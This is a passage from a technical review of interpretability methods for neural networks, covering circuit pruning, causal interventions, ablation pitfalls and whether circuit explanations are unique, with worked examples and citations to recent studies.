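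To show more, the experimenter would have to compare the two circuits layer by layer on the same drawings. *Curve Detectors* describes several properties to look for. In conv2d2, some units prefer several concentric curves, and others respond to an edge with short lines sticking out of it. Echoes should appear in the artificial counterparts of the mixed3a units and be gone in those of the mixed3b units. If the artificial circuit never had echoes, it would produce the same final tuning in a different way.

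Another option is to replace a layer with artificial units and feed their output to the later learned units. Networks A and B show why this is a stricter test. At (3, 1), A's two hidden units have values 2 and 0. If B's output unit receives these values, its weights give 2 × 2 + 0 = 4 instead of the correct contrast, 2. The transplant therefore reveals a difference between the networks that no comparison of their outputs could.

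### Pruning a network down to a circuit

Writing a circuit for ten curve detectors by hand took a lot of work. Pruning is an automatic alternative that removes connections as long as the network still performs well. Andrade and Konkle (2025) applied it to each of AlexNet's 1,000 category units in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*.

One experiment estimated how much each connection contributes to a category unit by multiplying the connection's activation by the gradient of the unit's activation, then averaging over images. The connections with the lowest scores were removed first. To test the remaining circuit, the category unit's activation was replaced with the pruned circuit's version, and one constant was fitted to correct for any overall shift. The circuit substitution accuracy is the share of the category's images that the network then labels correctly,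 minus the share of other images that it wrongly gives that label.

On new images, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. Their average sparsity was 45.3%, so about half of the connections remained. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), from the same laboratory, reports much smaller circuits, which needed a median of only 5.0% of connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. The size of a circuit evidently depends a good deal on the procedure and the threshold. Even 5% of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights is 3 million, so most of the work of reading the computation from the weights remains after pruning.

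Surprisingly, moderate pruning often improved the score. The median circuit peaked at 188% of the unpruned baseline, with 13.3% of its connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference.

A circuit that does so much better than the network cannot be doing the same thing. Ignoring false alarms, if the full network recognises 50 of 100 pictures of a category and the pruned circuit recognises 94, the two must disagree on at least 44 pictures. A score of exactly 100% would not establish faithfulness either, because the circuit could recognise a different 50. As pruning continues from the peak down to 5% of connections, the typical score falls from 188% to 85%, passing 100% where the gains from lost inhibition happen to balance the damage.

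The scoring rule may contribute to this effect. As Andrade and Konkle describe it, the score is an estimated contribution, which can be negative. The lowest scores then belong to the connections that most reduce the unit's activation, so pruning removes inhibition first. In Network B at (3, 1), for example, the rectified difference contributes 4 and the signed difference contributes −2. Removing the negative contribution doubles the response, but the remaining circuit no longer computes the contrast.

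A faithfulness test should compare the circuit with the original network on each image, including those the network gets wrong. It should compare the unit's activation as well as the final label, because quite different activations can lead to the same label.

### Contributions and concept graphs

A unit can be highly active without affecting the output, or can affect it mainly by inhibiting something. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses units' contributions to the output instead of their activations. The paper uses integrated gradients, which add up a unit's effect on the output as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual image. Apart from numerical error, the contributions of a layer's units add up to the change in the output. A sparse autoencoder then groups channels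 that tend to contribute together into sets called modes.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, removing the top 2% of channels in the two modes most closely associated with black widow spiders sharply reduced accuracy on black widows but hardly changed accuracy on other categories. Keeping only those channels left a network that could classify black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 categories, disabling a category required removing fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than by activation.

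These experiments show which channels matter for a category, but not how those channels recognise it. The modes also cover only positive contributions, so they would leave out half of a high-low frequency detector, which depends on inhibition as much as on excitation.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, come closer to describing the steps of a computation by drawing a graph across layers. Each node is a concept, meaning a direction in one layer's activation space, and each link measures how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. In one example, ResNet-50 had labelled a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph showed one route from the striped legs and face to "tiger cat" and another from the upper part of the picture to "boxer".

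Kim and colleagues tested the links by removing or restoring earlier concepts in order of estimated importance and measuring the effect on a later one. Links based on integrated gradients predicted the effects best. When the researchers restored only the concepts with positive contributions, the later concept sometimes matched its target direction better than with all of them present. The match returned to normal once they restored the negative ones. The pruned circuits showed the same effect, and this result supports the explanation that missing inhibition causes it.

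The concepts also only approximate the activations. The part of the activation vector they left out was 37% to 69% as long as the vector itself, depending on the layer. The graph therefore describes a network that runs on approximate activations, and any step that depends on the missing part will not appear in it.

### Limits of reading the weights

Small weights can matter even when each one looks negligible, because their contributions add up. Suppose a unit has ten inputs with weights of 1 and a thousand with weights of 0.05, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 10. If the small ones have random signs, their sum will typically be about 1.6 in either direction, but if they are all positive it will be 50. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small weights matter. For a single layer, an experimenter can check this exactly by calculating how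 much of the value before ReLU comes from the identified inputs on each image.

Weights are also hard to interpret when features share units. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, as Olah and colleagues point out. Gorton's sparse autoencoders show that unit 44 in conv2d1 takes part in features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns, so a large weight from it doesn't reveal which of these the later unit uses. They also split unit 376 in mixed3b, one of the boundary detectors that high-low frequency units feed, into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Reading weights between features instead of units can help, but ReLU still acts on each unit separately, so the features can interact in ways those weights don't show.

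In a vision transformer, the problem is more basic because the connections between positions change from image to image. An attention layer updates each patch of the image with a weighted average of information from all the patches, and it recalculates the weights for each image. If two patches receive match scores of 2 and 0, for example, the layer gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If another image reverses the scores, the weights swap too, even though the trained parameters are the same. ReLU also makes a network's effective weights depend on the image, but it can only switch a unit's connections on or off.

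An experimenter can record the attention weights for one image, hold them fixed and trace the circuit as in a convolutional network, but the result applies only to that image. Attention also moves information between patches, so a feature can be active in a different place from the pixels that caused it. In a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, Kim and colleagues found a feature whose most active patches seemed arbitrary. When they traced its activation back to the pixels, it came from three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in another. Melander and colleagues' ablations also worked less well in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks. Anyone making a claim about a circuit in such a network has to state how the image determines the attention weights, as well as what information the patches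 exchange.

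## Intervening on the parts of the circuit

When a network has too many weights to read, an experimenter can change an activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Changing the unit for ReLU(a − b) distinguishes networks A and B, even though their outputs for |a − b| agree on every pair of pixels.

Ablation silences the unit, usually by setting its activation to zero. If the response changes, it depended on that unit, at least for that input. Driving sets the unit's activation high when the image would leave it low. If the response then appears, the unit is enough to produce it, given the rest of the network. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter records the unit's activation on one input, the source, and substitutes it for the unit's activation on another input, the base. The target computation implies a particular output for each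 base and source, so comparing that output with the network's actual output can show which quantity the unit carries.

The table gives the outputs of A and B, and of a network in which the chosen unit relays the already computed contrast.

| Intervention on the unit | Network A | Network B | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Silenced at (3, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Driven to 5 at (2, 2) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
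| Value from (5, 1) substituted at (3, 1) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Value from (5, 1) substituted at (1, 3) | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The first three interventions separate A from B, but not A from the relay. When the first pixel is brighter, ReLU(a − b) equals the whole contrast, so the two units hold the same value. The last swap separates all three networks because the second pixel is brighter in its base input. Base and source inputs therefore need to be chosen as carefully as any other stimulus.

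### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementing an algorithm, which requires interventions on the network and on the algorithm to match, translates into a test:

1. Write the target computation as variables with rules. For A, these are p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a) and an output of p + q.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, and state how that part's activation translates into the variable's value.
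3. Choose a base and a source. In the target computation, give one variable its source value, leave the others at their base values and work out the output.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network and let it run on.
5. Repeat this for every variable and many pairs of inputs, and count how often the two outputs agree.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's "interchange intervention accuracy", and say that 100% is uncommon in practice. At 100%, the algorithm is a faithful description of the network under the swaps tested, although another algorithm may match the network equally well on the same swaps.

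Even a low score can overstate how well a network matches the algorithm. Using (3, 1), (1, 3) and (5, 1) as both bases and sources gives nine pairs. When only the unit for p is swapped, Network A matches the algorithm on all nine. Network B matches only on the three pairs whose base and source are the same input, where the swap leaves the unit's value unchanged. It scores zero on the swaps that do change the value, which are the informative ones. If the output is a yes-or-no answer and half the swaps should change it, a network that never changes its answer scores 50%.

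A similar test applies to channel 40, the supposed energy-model unit. The base is a grating at a phase where A² is 1 and B² is 0, and the source is the same grating an eighth of a cycle later, where both are 0.5. If the channel computes the energy, replacing the base values of the eight units for A² with their source values should halve its response. If the channel instead adds the rectified outputs of the two filters and their opposites, the response should fall only to about 71%. If an earlier unit has already computed the energy and the channel relays it, the response should not change.

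Swapping the values of particular units assumes that those units carry the variable. Wu and colleagues' alternative, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps values along some of the rotated axes. Because training adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the intended effect, the experimenter has to measure success on new inputs.

### Same or different

Judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation has become a test case for vision transformers. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained transformers on this task and, separately, on the simpler task of judging whether two objects match. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if they matched in both. Random variation in the colours kept the networks from succeeding by comparing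 single pixels.

For the simpler task, the proposed algorithm extracts each object's shape and colour, compares them, and answers "same" if both match. Attention patterns in a network pretrained with CLIP fitted this order. In the first six of its twelve layers, patches of an object attended strongly to other patches of the same object, and attention between the two objects peaked in the seventh. On the puzzle, attention within each pair peaked before attention between pairs. But attention shows only where information can flow, so Lepori and colleagues also intervened.

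In one example, the base image shows an orange object and a brown one of the same shape. The experimenters replaced the colour part of the orange object's activations with that of a brown object in a source image. If the network compares separate representations of colour, its answer should change from "different" to "same". The correct answer for the source image was also "different", so a swap that only carried over the source's answer would fail. In the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 networks, swaps of colour alone and of shape alone succeeded. From layer 5 onwards, success in the CLIP network fell to chance or below, as expected if the comparison had already happened. Taking the property from the wrong object in the source image never succeeded more often than chance.

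The test was weaker for the puzzle because, in about half of the swaps, transferring only the source image's overall answer, with no colour or shape, would have produced the right result. A success rate near 50% in the later layers is therefore no evidence that those layers hold object properties.

To examine the comparison itself, Lepori and colleagues used two further interventions, replacing the colour or shape representations of both objects with invented vectors, either identical or different, and checking whether the network's answer matched. This worked best with sums of two real representations, less well with averages and hardly at all with random vectors. The comparison therefore extends beyond memorised objects, but it isn't a general test of equality.

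For the puzzle, they trained a linear decoder to find directions that stand for "same" and "different" within a pair. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair in layer 5 reliably made the CLIP network behave as if the pair did not match. The network's behaviour changed little when they added the direction a pair already had. In deeper layers, the decoder could still read the judgement almost perfectly, but adding the "different" direction no longer made the network treat a matching pair as different. The information was still there, but the network no longer used it in that form.

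| Pretraining | Two objects | Puzzle | Realistic pictures of two objects | Separate stages in attention | Adding a direction changes a pair's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | Clear | Reliably |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | Fairly clear | Reliably |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | Loose | Much less well |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | None | Much less well |
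| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | None | Much less well |

A network trained to fill in hidden image patches (MAE) solved 93.4% of the puzzles with little sign of the proposed algorithm. Someone judging by accuracy alone could easily have concluded that it used the same method as the CLIP network. Interventions on the DINOv2 network succeeded on the simple drawings, but the network did no better than guessing on realistic pictures, even though its attention still showed two stages. A successful intervention therefore supports a claim only for the kind of image used.

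Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the two stages help a network learn. A transformer trained on the puzzle from scratch scored 50.1%. Rewarding it only for keeping shape and colour separate raised the score to 54.4%, while rewarding the expected order of attention alone left it at 50.1%. With both rewards, it scored 94.1%. The two stages evidently help when training from scratch, but the MAE network shows that a pretrained transformer can do well without clear stages.

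It is less certain that these networks represent whole objects in photographs. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a decoder applied to several pretrained transformers can tell whether two patches belong to the same object, though it does so poorly for MAE. According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), that signal weakens as the patches get farther apart, and it groups separate objects more readily when they belong to the same class. Lepori and colleagues' objects covered at most four neighbouring patches, too few to reveal this effect of distance. Both later results come from decoding, and the 2026 paper names an intervention on positional information as the clearest next step.

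A swap can also fail because it is made in the wrong place. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on the left-to-right order of two coloured squares. Swapping activations only in the patches that contained the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping whole strips, including the background, did. Someone who tried only the first swap might have concluded that the network did not use the squares' order.

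A swap can also change more than intended. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by using two images that differ in one attribute of one object. After the swap, the experimenter asks the model about that object and about an unchanged one. If both answers change, the swap has disturbed more than the attribute.

### Driving and suppressing face units

Lepori and colleagues tested an algorithm with several steps, whereas many ablation studies test only whether units selective for a category matter for recognising it. A recent example is *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, in which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) study Topo-Omni, a network for images, sound and text. They placed its units on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike, so units with similar preferences form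 clusters.

Face units were identified by comparing responses to videos of faces and of objects. The intervention uses the difference between these units' average activations for faces and for all other categories. Adding this difference to the units' activations pushes them towards a face response, and subtracting it suppresses that response.

Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the network report a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part of the network reduced face identification almost to zero and largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing units selective for the other categories reduced face identification only modestly. This control shows that suppressing an arbitrary group of selective units isn't enough to abolish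 face identification.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for face perception in the model. The driving result supports sufficiency in the sense that activating these units can make the model report a face. The suppression result is less direct evidence of necessity because suppression didn't silence the units. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 for faces and 1 for everything else. Suppression subtracts the difference, 4, so an average face response falls to 1, the unit's average for non-faces. Later layers therefore receive evidence against a face, which may outweigh correct evidence from other units. Setting all the face units to a value that carries no information about category would better test whether the network can recognise faces without them.

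Neither intervention shows how the network recognises a face. A group of relays would give the same results, and so would units that detect a hairline above two dark spots, if later layers respond to that pattern as they would to a face. To test a particular account, the experimenter would have to predict the effect of swapping each intermediate quantity it proposes, such as the distance between the eyes, and then make the swaps.

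Such selective effects also don't require the clusters. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle lesioned category-selective units in networks that had learned from natural images without category labels, and these lesions also caused separate recognition deficits.

### Selectivity and the effect of ablation

A unit's selectivity does not always seem to predict its importance, so an experimenter still needs to ablate the unit. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) summarises a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues in which most units had little effect on overall accuracy, and a unit's selectivity for a class did not correlate strongly with the effect of removing it.

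Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialised unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a bed-selective unit from a network that sorts scenes into 365 categories hardly changed overall accuracy. Even if accuracy on one category fell from 60% to zero, the average over all 365 would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. A unit's selectivity did predict its importance to particular categories reasonably well. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that gains on other categories can hide a loss on one.

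Redundancy further complicates the comparison. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews work in which removing single units suggested that selectivity is unimportant, but removing many together suggested that it is beneficial. Removing class-selective units also does more damage early in training than later.

Ablation also can't establish whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impaired them. This is consistent with the result for beds, because a trained network can depend on a unit even if another network could have learned the task without one like it.

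Calling a unit necessary also requires naming the outcome it is necessary for. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) reports that category-selective units in 35 networks were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the matching human brain regions. Those units may still be necessary for the networks themselves to recognize the category.

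### When later layers compensate

Silencing a unit may have no effect because a later unit takes over its role. For example, if we add a unit r = ReLU(a − b − p) to network A and make the output p + q + r, then r is zero on every ordinary input because p already supplies the positive part of a − b. Silencing p at (3, 1) raises r from 0 to 2, so the output stays at 2. This makes p seem unimportant, although it normally produces the entire output at that input.

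Whether a swap reveals this depends on the value swapped in. Giving p its value from (5, 1) produces an output of 4, as the algorithm predicts. Giving it the smaller value from (2, 1) should produce 1, but r makes up the difference and the output is again 2.

One can check whether later units compensate for an ablation by recording them during the ablation, then repeating the ablation with those units held at their normal values. Silencing p with r held at 0 reduces the output to 0, as does silencing both together. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later parts of language models partly compensate for missing attention heads, by an amount that varies between inputs, so the check should cover individual images as well as the average.

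The experimenter should also decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) set the limit for negligible dependence on visual information at 5% of the full effect before anyone inspected the layers.

### Activity outside the normal range

A large effect can lead to the opposite error of overstating a unit's role. Zero may be a highly abnormal value for a unit whose activation is usually between 40 and 60, and later layers may respond to the abnormality itself. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. A network with fixed weights does not recover, so an experimenter who silences a unit sees only the initial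 disruption.

*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* recommends replacing activations with those from a matched image instead of with zeros. If the two images differ only in the property of interest, the replacement removes or changes that property while keeping each activation at a value the network produces.

A swap can combine values that are each normal but never occur together on ordinary inputs. If network A runs on the base input (1, 3) with p taken from its run on (5, 1), p is 4 and q is 2, whereas on ordinary inputs at least one of them is always zero. A's output unit only adds them, so the result still follows the algorithm, but a more complex later layer might behave differently. To check for this, the experimenter can compare each altered activity pattern with the patterns that ordinary images produce, and report separately the swaps that create patterns unlike them.

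That comparison depends on the network. Substituting p from (5, 1) at (3, 1) sets A's hidden units to 4 and 0, the same values they have for (5, 1). In B, the same swap leaves the rectified difference at 4 and the signed difference, b − a, at −2, a combination that no input produces. The swap still refutes the claim that B uses A's algorithm, but B's output of 6 doesn't show how B handles real images.

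### A dormant pathway

Learned directions allow a subtler failure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show it in a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

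Swapping activity along the direction that weights the first two units equally, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when only the third unit is swapped. The swap along the combined direction succeeds by using variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. Someone who looked only at the output would think that this direction normally carries the number.

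Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The swaps altered information about the order of the names to make the model prefer "John" to the correct "Mary". A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred "John" on average.

| Activity swapped | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
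|---|---|---|
| Learned direction inside layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All units inside layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, removing the disconnected part (the part that the relevant later components don't read) made little difference. Inside layer 8, removing that part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping every unit at once had none of the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues used these two checks to detect a dormant pathway.

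Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as facts about distributed representations. They also consider an accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own studies often reach much higher accuracies, around 85% in one case. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components can share a signal, so a component may matter even if it changes few answers by itself. Even a high accuracy can be misleading. When Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall in a larger model, learned directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared once they removed the disconnected part of those directions.

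Wu and colleagues' better objection is that a direction everyone accepts can fail the first check. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction in the copying network, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the wrong direction does better on the check. But a swap along a direction requires a length of 1, and rescaling what remains to that length gives 5 for both. Only one direction can affect a single output, so the check can't distinguish the two candidates.

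Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles. If the claim is about single units, that rotation isn't allowed, and the two swaps can be distinguished by their activations. The misleading swap moves the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces, while swapping the third unit leaves the second at 0.

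In a transformer, earlier components can pass information to later layers only through the residual stream. Lepori and colleagues made their learned swaps there for this reason, so a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation of their results on shape and colour.

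## Checking whether another explanation fits equally well

Even if an account of a unit has passed every test so far, from the separating stimuli to the swaps, a different circuit or algorithm might have passed them too. A mechanism is identifiable when only one account of it fits the evidence, just as statisticians call a parameter identifiable when the data can determine a single value for it.

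Researchers rarely state the assumption that an explanation is unique, but their wording often implies it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give several examples, including the phrase "the curve circuit" in the work on InceptionV1. To find out whether explanations are unique, they trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

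Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An explanation has to name the intermediate logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the units that implement them.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they kept every subnetwork that still computed XOR after they had deleted everything else, then looked for all the ways to read its units as logic gates. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for sets of units that matched its intermediate values under every swap. Uniqueness failed in all four places where it could:

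| Question | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 subnetworks do so perfectly |
| Which gates does one subnetwork use? | 535.8 consistent readings on average |
| Which algorithm do the swaps support? | Both of the two tested |
| Which units carry that algorithm? | 159 perfect placements, counting both algorithms |

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from an algorithm. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. The case closest to vision is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, only three units wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

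These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one subnetwork, and several differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, one hidden unit is active unless both inputs are true, and a second is active only if neither is. A later unit may compute the OR of these two or copy the first. Both readings give the same output on every input, because the first unit is active whenever the second is. Forcing the first off and the second on would make the outputs differ, but no input produces that state.

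The swaps also rule out more explanations than you would expect from the totals. In the network that contains this subnetwork, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR and only four passed, so the swaps greatly narrowed the list but did not single out one formula.

### Why the smallest circuit is not enough

Choosing the smallest circuit can fail to identify the right explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network that has only two internal units. Both units copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is active. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, unit A alone reproduces the output, and so does unit B alone. These two circuits are the same size, so we can't choose between them by size, and the network actually uses both units.

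Intervening on single units distinguishes between the accounts. If X is 0 and the experimenter switches B on, the network's output changes to 1. The account with A alone predicts no change, so this result rules it out. The same test on A rules out the account with B alone, leaving only the account with both units.

In large networks, we should expect several circuits to fit almost equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of connections. Twenty connections have about a million subsets. If each connection adds between 0 and 1 to an output, every total lies between 0 and 20, so on average about 50 subsets fall within each step of 0.001. A circuit that matches the output by such a coincidence should fail the test that A failed, because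 changing a connection it omits will change the network's output.

How often alternatives exist also depends on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined language models from three families, testing every subset of the neuron groups that such a study would report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It would therefore make sense to check ambiguous images separately in a vision network.

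According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equally good ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the search on new photographs. Small changes to the images can then distinguish between circuits that look equally good. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows pairs of similarly sized circuits from image classifiers in which only one is provably robust to such changes.

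### When the translation does the work

Swaps are much weaker evidence if the experimenter may translate activations into the algorithm's variables in any way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the theorem mentioned at the start, that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it.

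If each image produces a different pattern of activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated translation between activations and the algorithm's variables can work like a lookup table. Each pattern identifies its image, and the image determines the value a variable should have. After a swap, the table supplies a pattern from which the later layers produce the required answer. The algorithm is therefore in the table, and the network has only given each image a distinct pattern.

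Digital images meet one of the theorem's conditions, since each pixel has a limited number of levels. A second condition is that no layer loses any information about the input. Network A violates it, because the pixel pairs (3, 1) and (4, 2) both produce 2 and 0 in its hidden units. No translation can recover the total brightness from those values, which rules out any algorithm that needs the total at that stage. Sutter and colleagues think that large networks come close to meeting the second condition in practice.

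Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the puzzle with two pairs of objects, the match got worse in the third layer of a small trained network when the translation was a rotation. With a flexible non-linear translation, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network. In untrained language models, a flexible translation reached 100% on the task of completing a sentence about two named people.

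The match was poor in one case, when the names in the test differed from those used to fit the translation. A translation that had captured something general about the network should have worked for new names too.

This suggests three precautions for a vision network:

- Fix the permitted translation before running the swaps. If the claim is about single ReLU units, there is nothing to fit.
- If a fitted translation is necessary, report the accuracy for simple and complicated ones, and fit the same translations to an untrained network.
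- Test on contents that played no part in the fitting, such as new shapes and colours.

Sutter and colleagues concede that nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger form of an old philosophical worry that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any system implements any computation. Many had presumed that causal requirements would remove that worry.

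Requiring a linear translation helps but does not guarantee a correct answer. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable in the claim. In one experiment, this produced a "variable" through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network a variable is.

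### The cost of ruling out the alternatives

If an experiment can separate two explanations, the experimenter still needs to know how many trials it will take. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on that number from a quantity called D*, which measures how far the true mechanism is from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. This distance is the average evidence per trial, in nats, that separates the two mechanisms when the experimenter divides the trials optimally among the available interventions.

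Suppose the experimenter accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim. Any procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually when it is true needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, where log is the natural logarithm. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01 nats, the minimum is about 300 trials, because log(20) is about 3. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

For channel 40, the claim might be that a swap gives the predicted response, within the allowed error, for more than 90% of pairs of photographs. If the true share is 95%, the nearest false case is a share of exactly 90%, and the distance is

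0.95 × log(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167 nats.

At least 180 swaps are then necessary. If the true share is 91%, the distance falls to about 0.00057 nats and the minimum rises to about 5,200 swaps. A margin one fifth as large requires almost thirty times as many swaps, because the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. Practical procedures need more than the minimum. In simulated audits of a language model, He and colleagues' own procedure needed a median of 2.3 times the minimum number of trials.

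D* depends on which parts of a system the experimenter can set or record. He and colleagues showed this with two noisy systems. In one, four units feed back into one another, and each fires when an odd number of the other three are active. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. For a given input, both systems have the same output probabilities two steps later, so D* is zero for any experiment that only sets the input and reads that output. Recording one interior unit as well distinguishes the systems at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches those odds in about four trials, while a badly chosen recording can take 53.

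Networks A and B are a noiseless version of this pair, so one recording is enough to distinguish them. On the input (3, 1), A's second hidden unit is 0 and B's signed difference is −2.

Networks that behave the same can also have circuits of different sizes. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked in each network for the smallest set of units that, when swapped, made the output follow the source input more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

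These sizes depend on the 90% threshold. If the best pair of units succeeds 90.1% of the time in one network and 89.9% in another, the reported sizes differ even though the networks are almost alike. A difference in size is therefore weak evidence that the networks use different algorithms.

The threshold also makes careless estimates risky. In language models, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. A researcher who relied on the raw success rates would have asserted such a claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. One reason is that the researcher picks the best of many candidate sets, and the best set often scores well partly by chance, as with the units tuned to numbers of dots.

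It is also much easier to show that at most three units suffice than to show that the circuit has three units. Finding one set of three that works proves the first claim, but the second also requires ruling out every smaller set. In the language models, this took about 1,000 interventions for all single attention heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all pairs.

All these measurements come from recurrent and language networks, so the numbers do not transfer to vision. The lower limit still applies, because it holds for any experiment with a defined set of interventions and outcomes, and so does the procedure, which needs only a series of successes and failures. In a convolutional network, the candidates would be sets of channels, and a success would be a response within the allowed error. The guarantee covers only images like those sampled, so a channel could pass on 95% of photographs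 and still fail badly on images found by an optimiser.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Several circuits can correspond to the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence. For instance, after A B C D and some other words, the input A B C should lead to D. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were.

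Circuits for the same group of words, rare or common, overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different groups (38.5% versus 36.6% in the largest model). Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than changing the words, although the circuits looked specialised for rare or common words.

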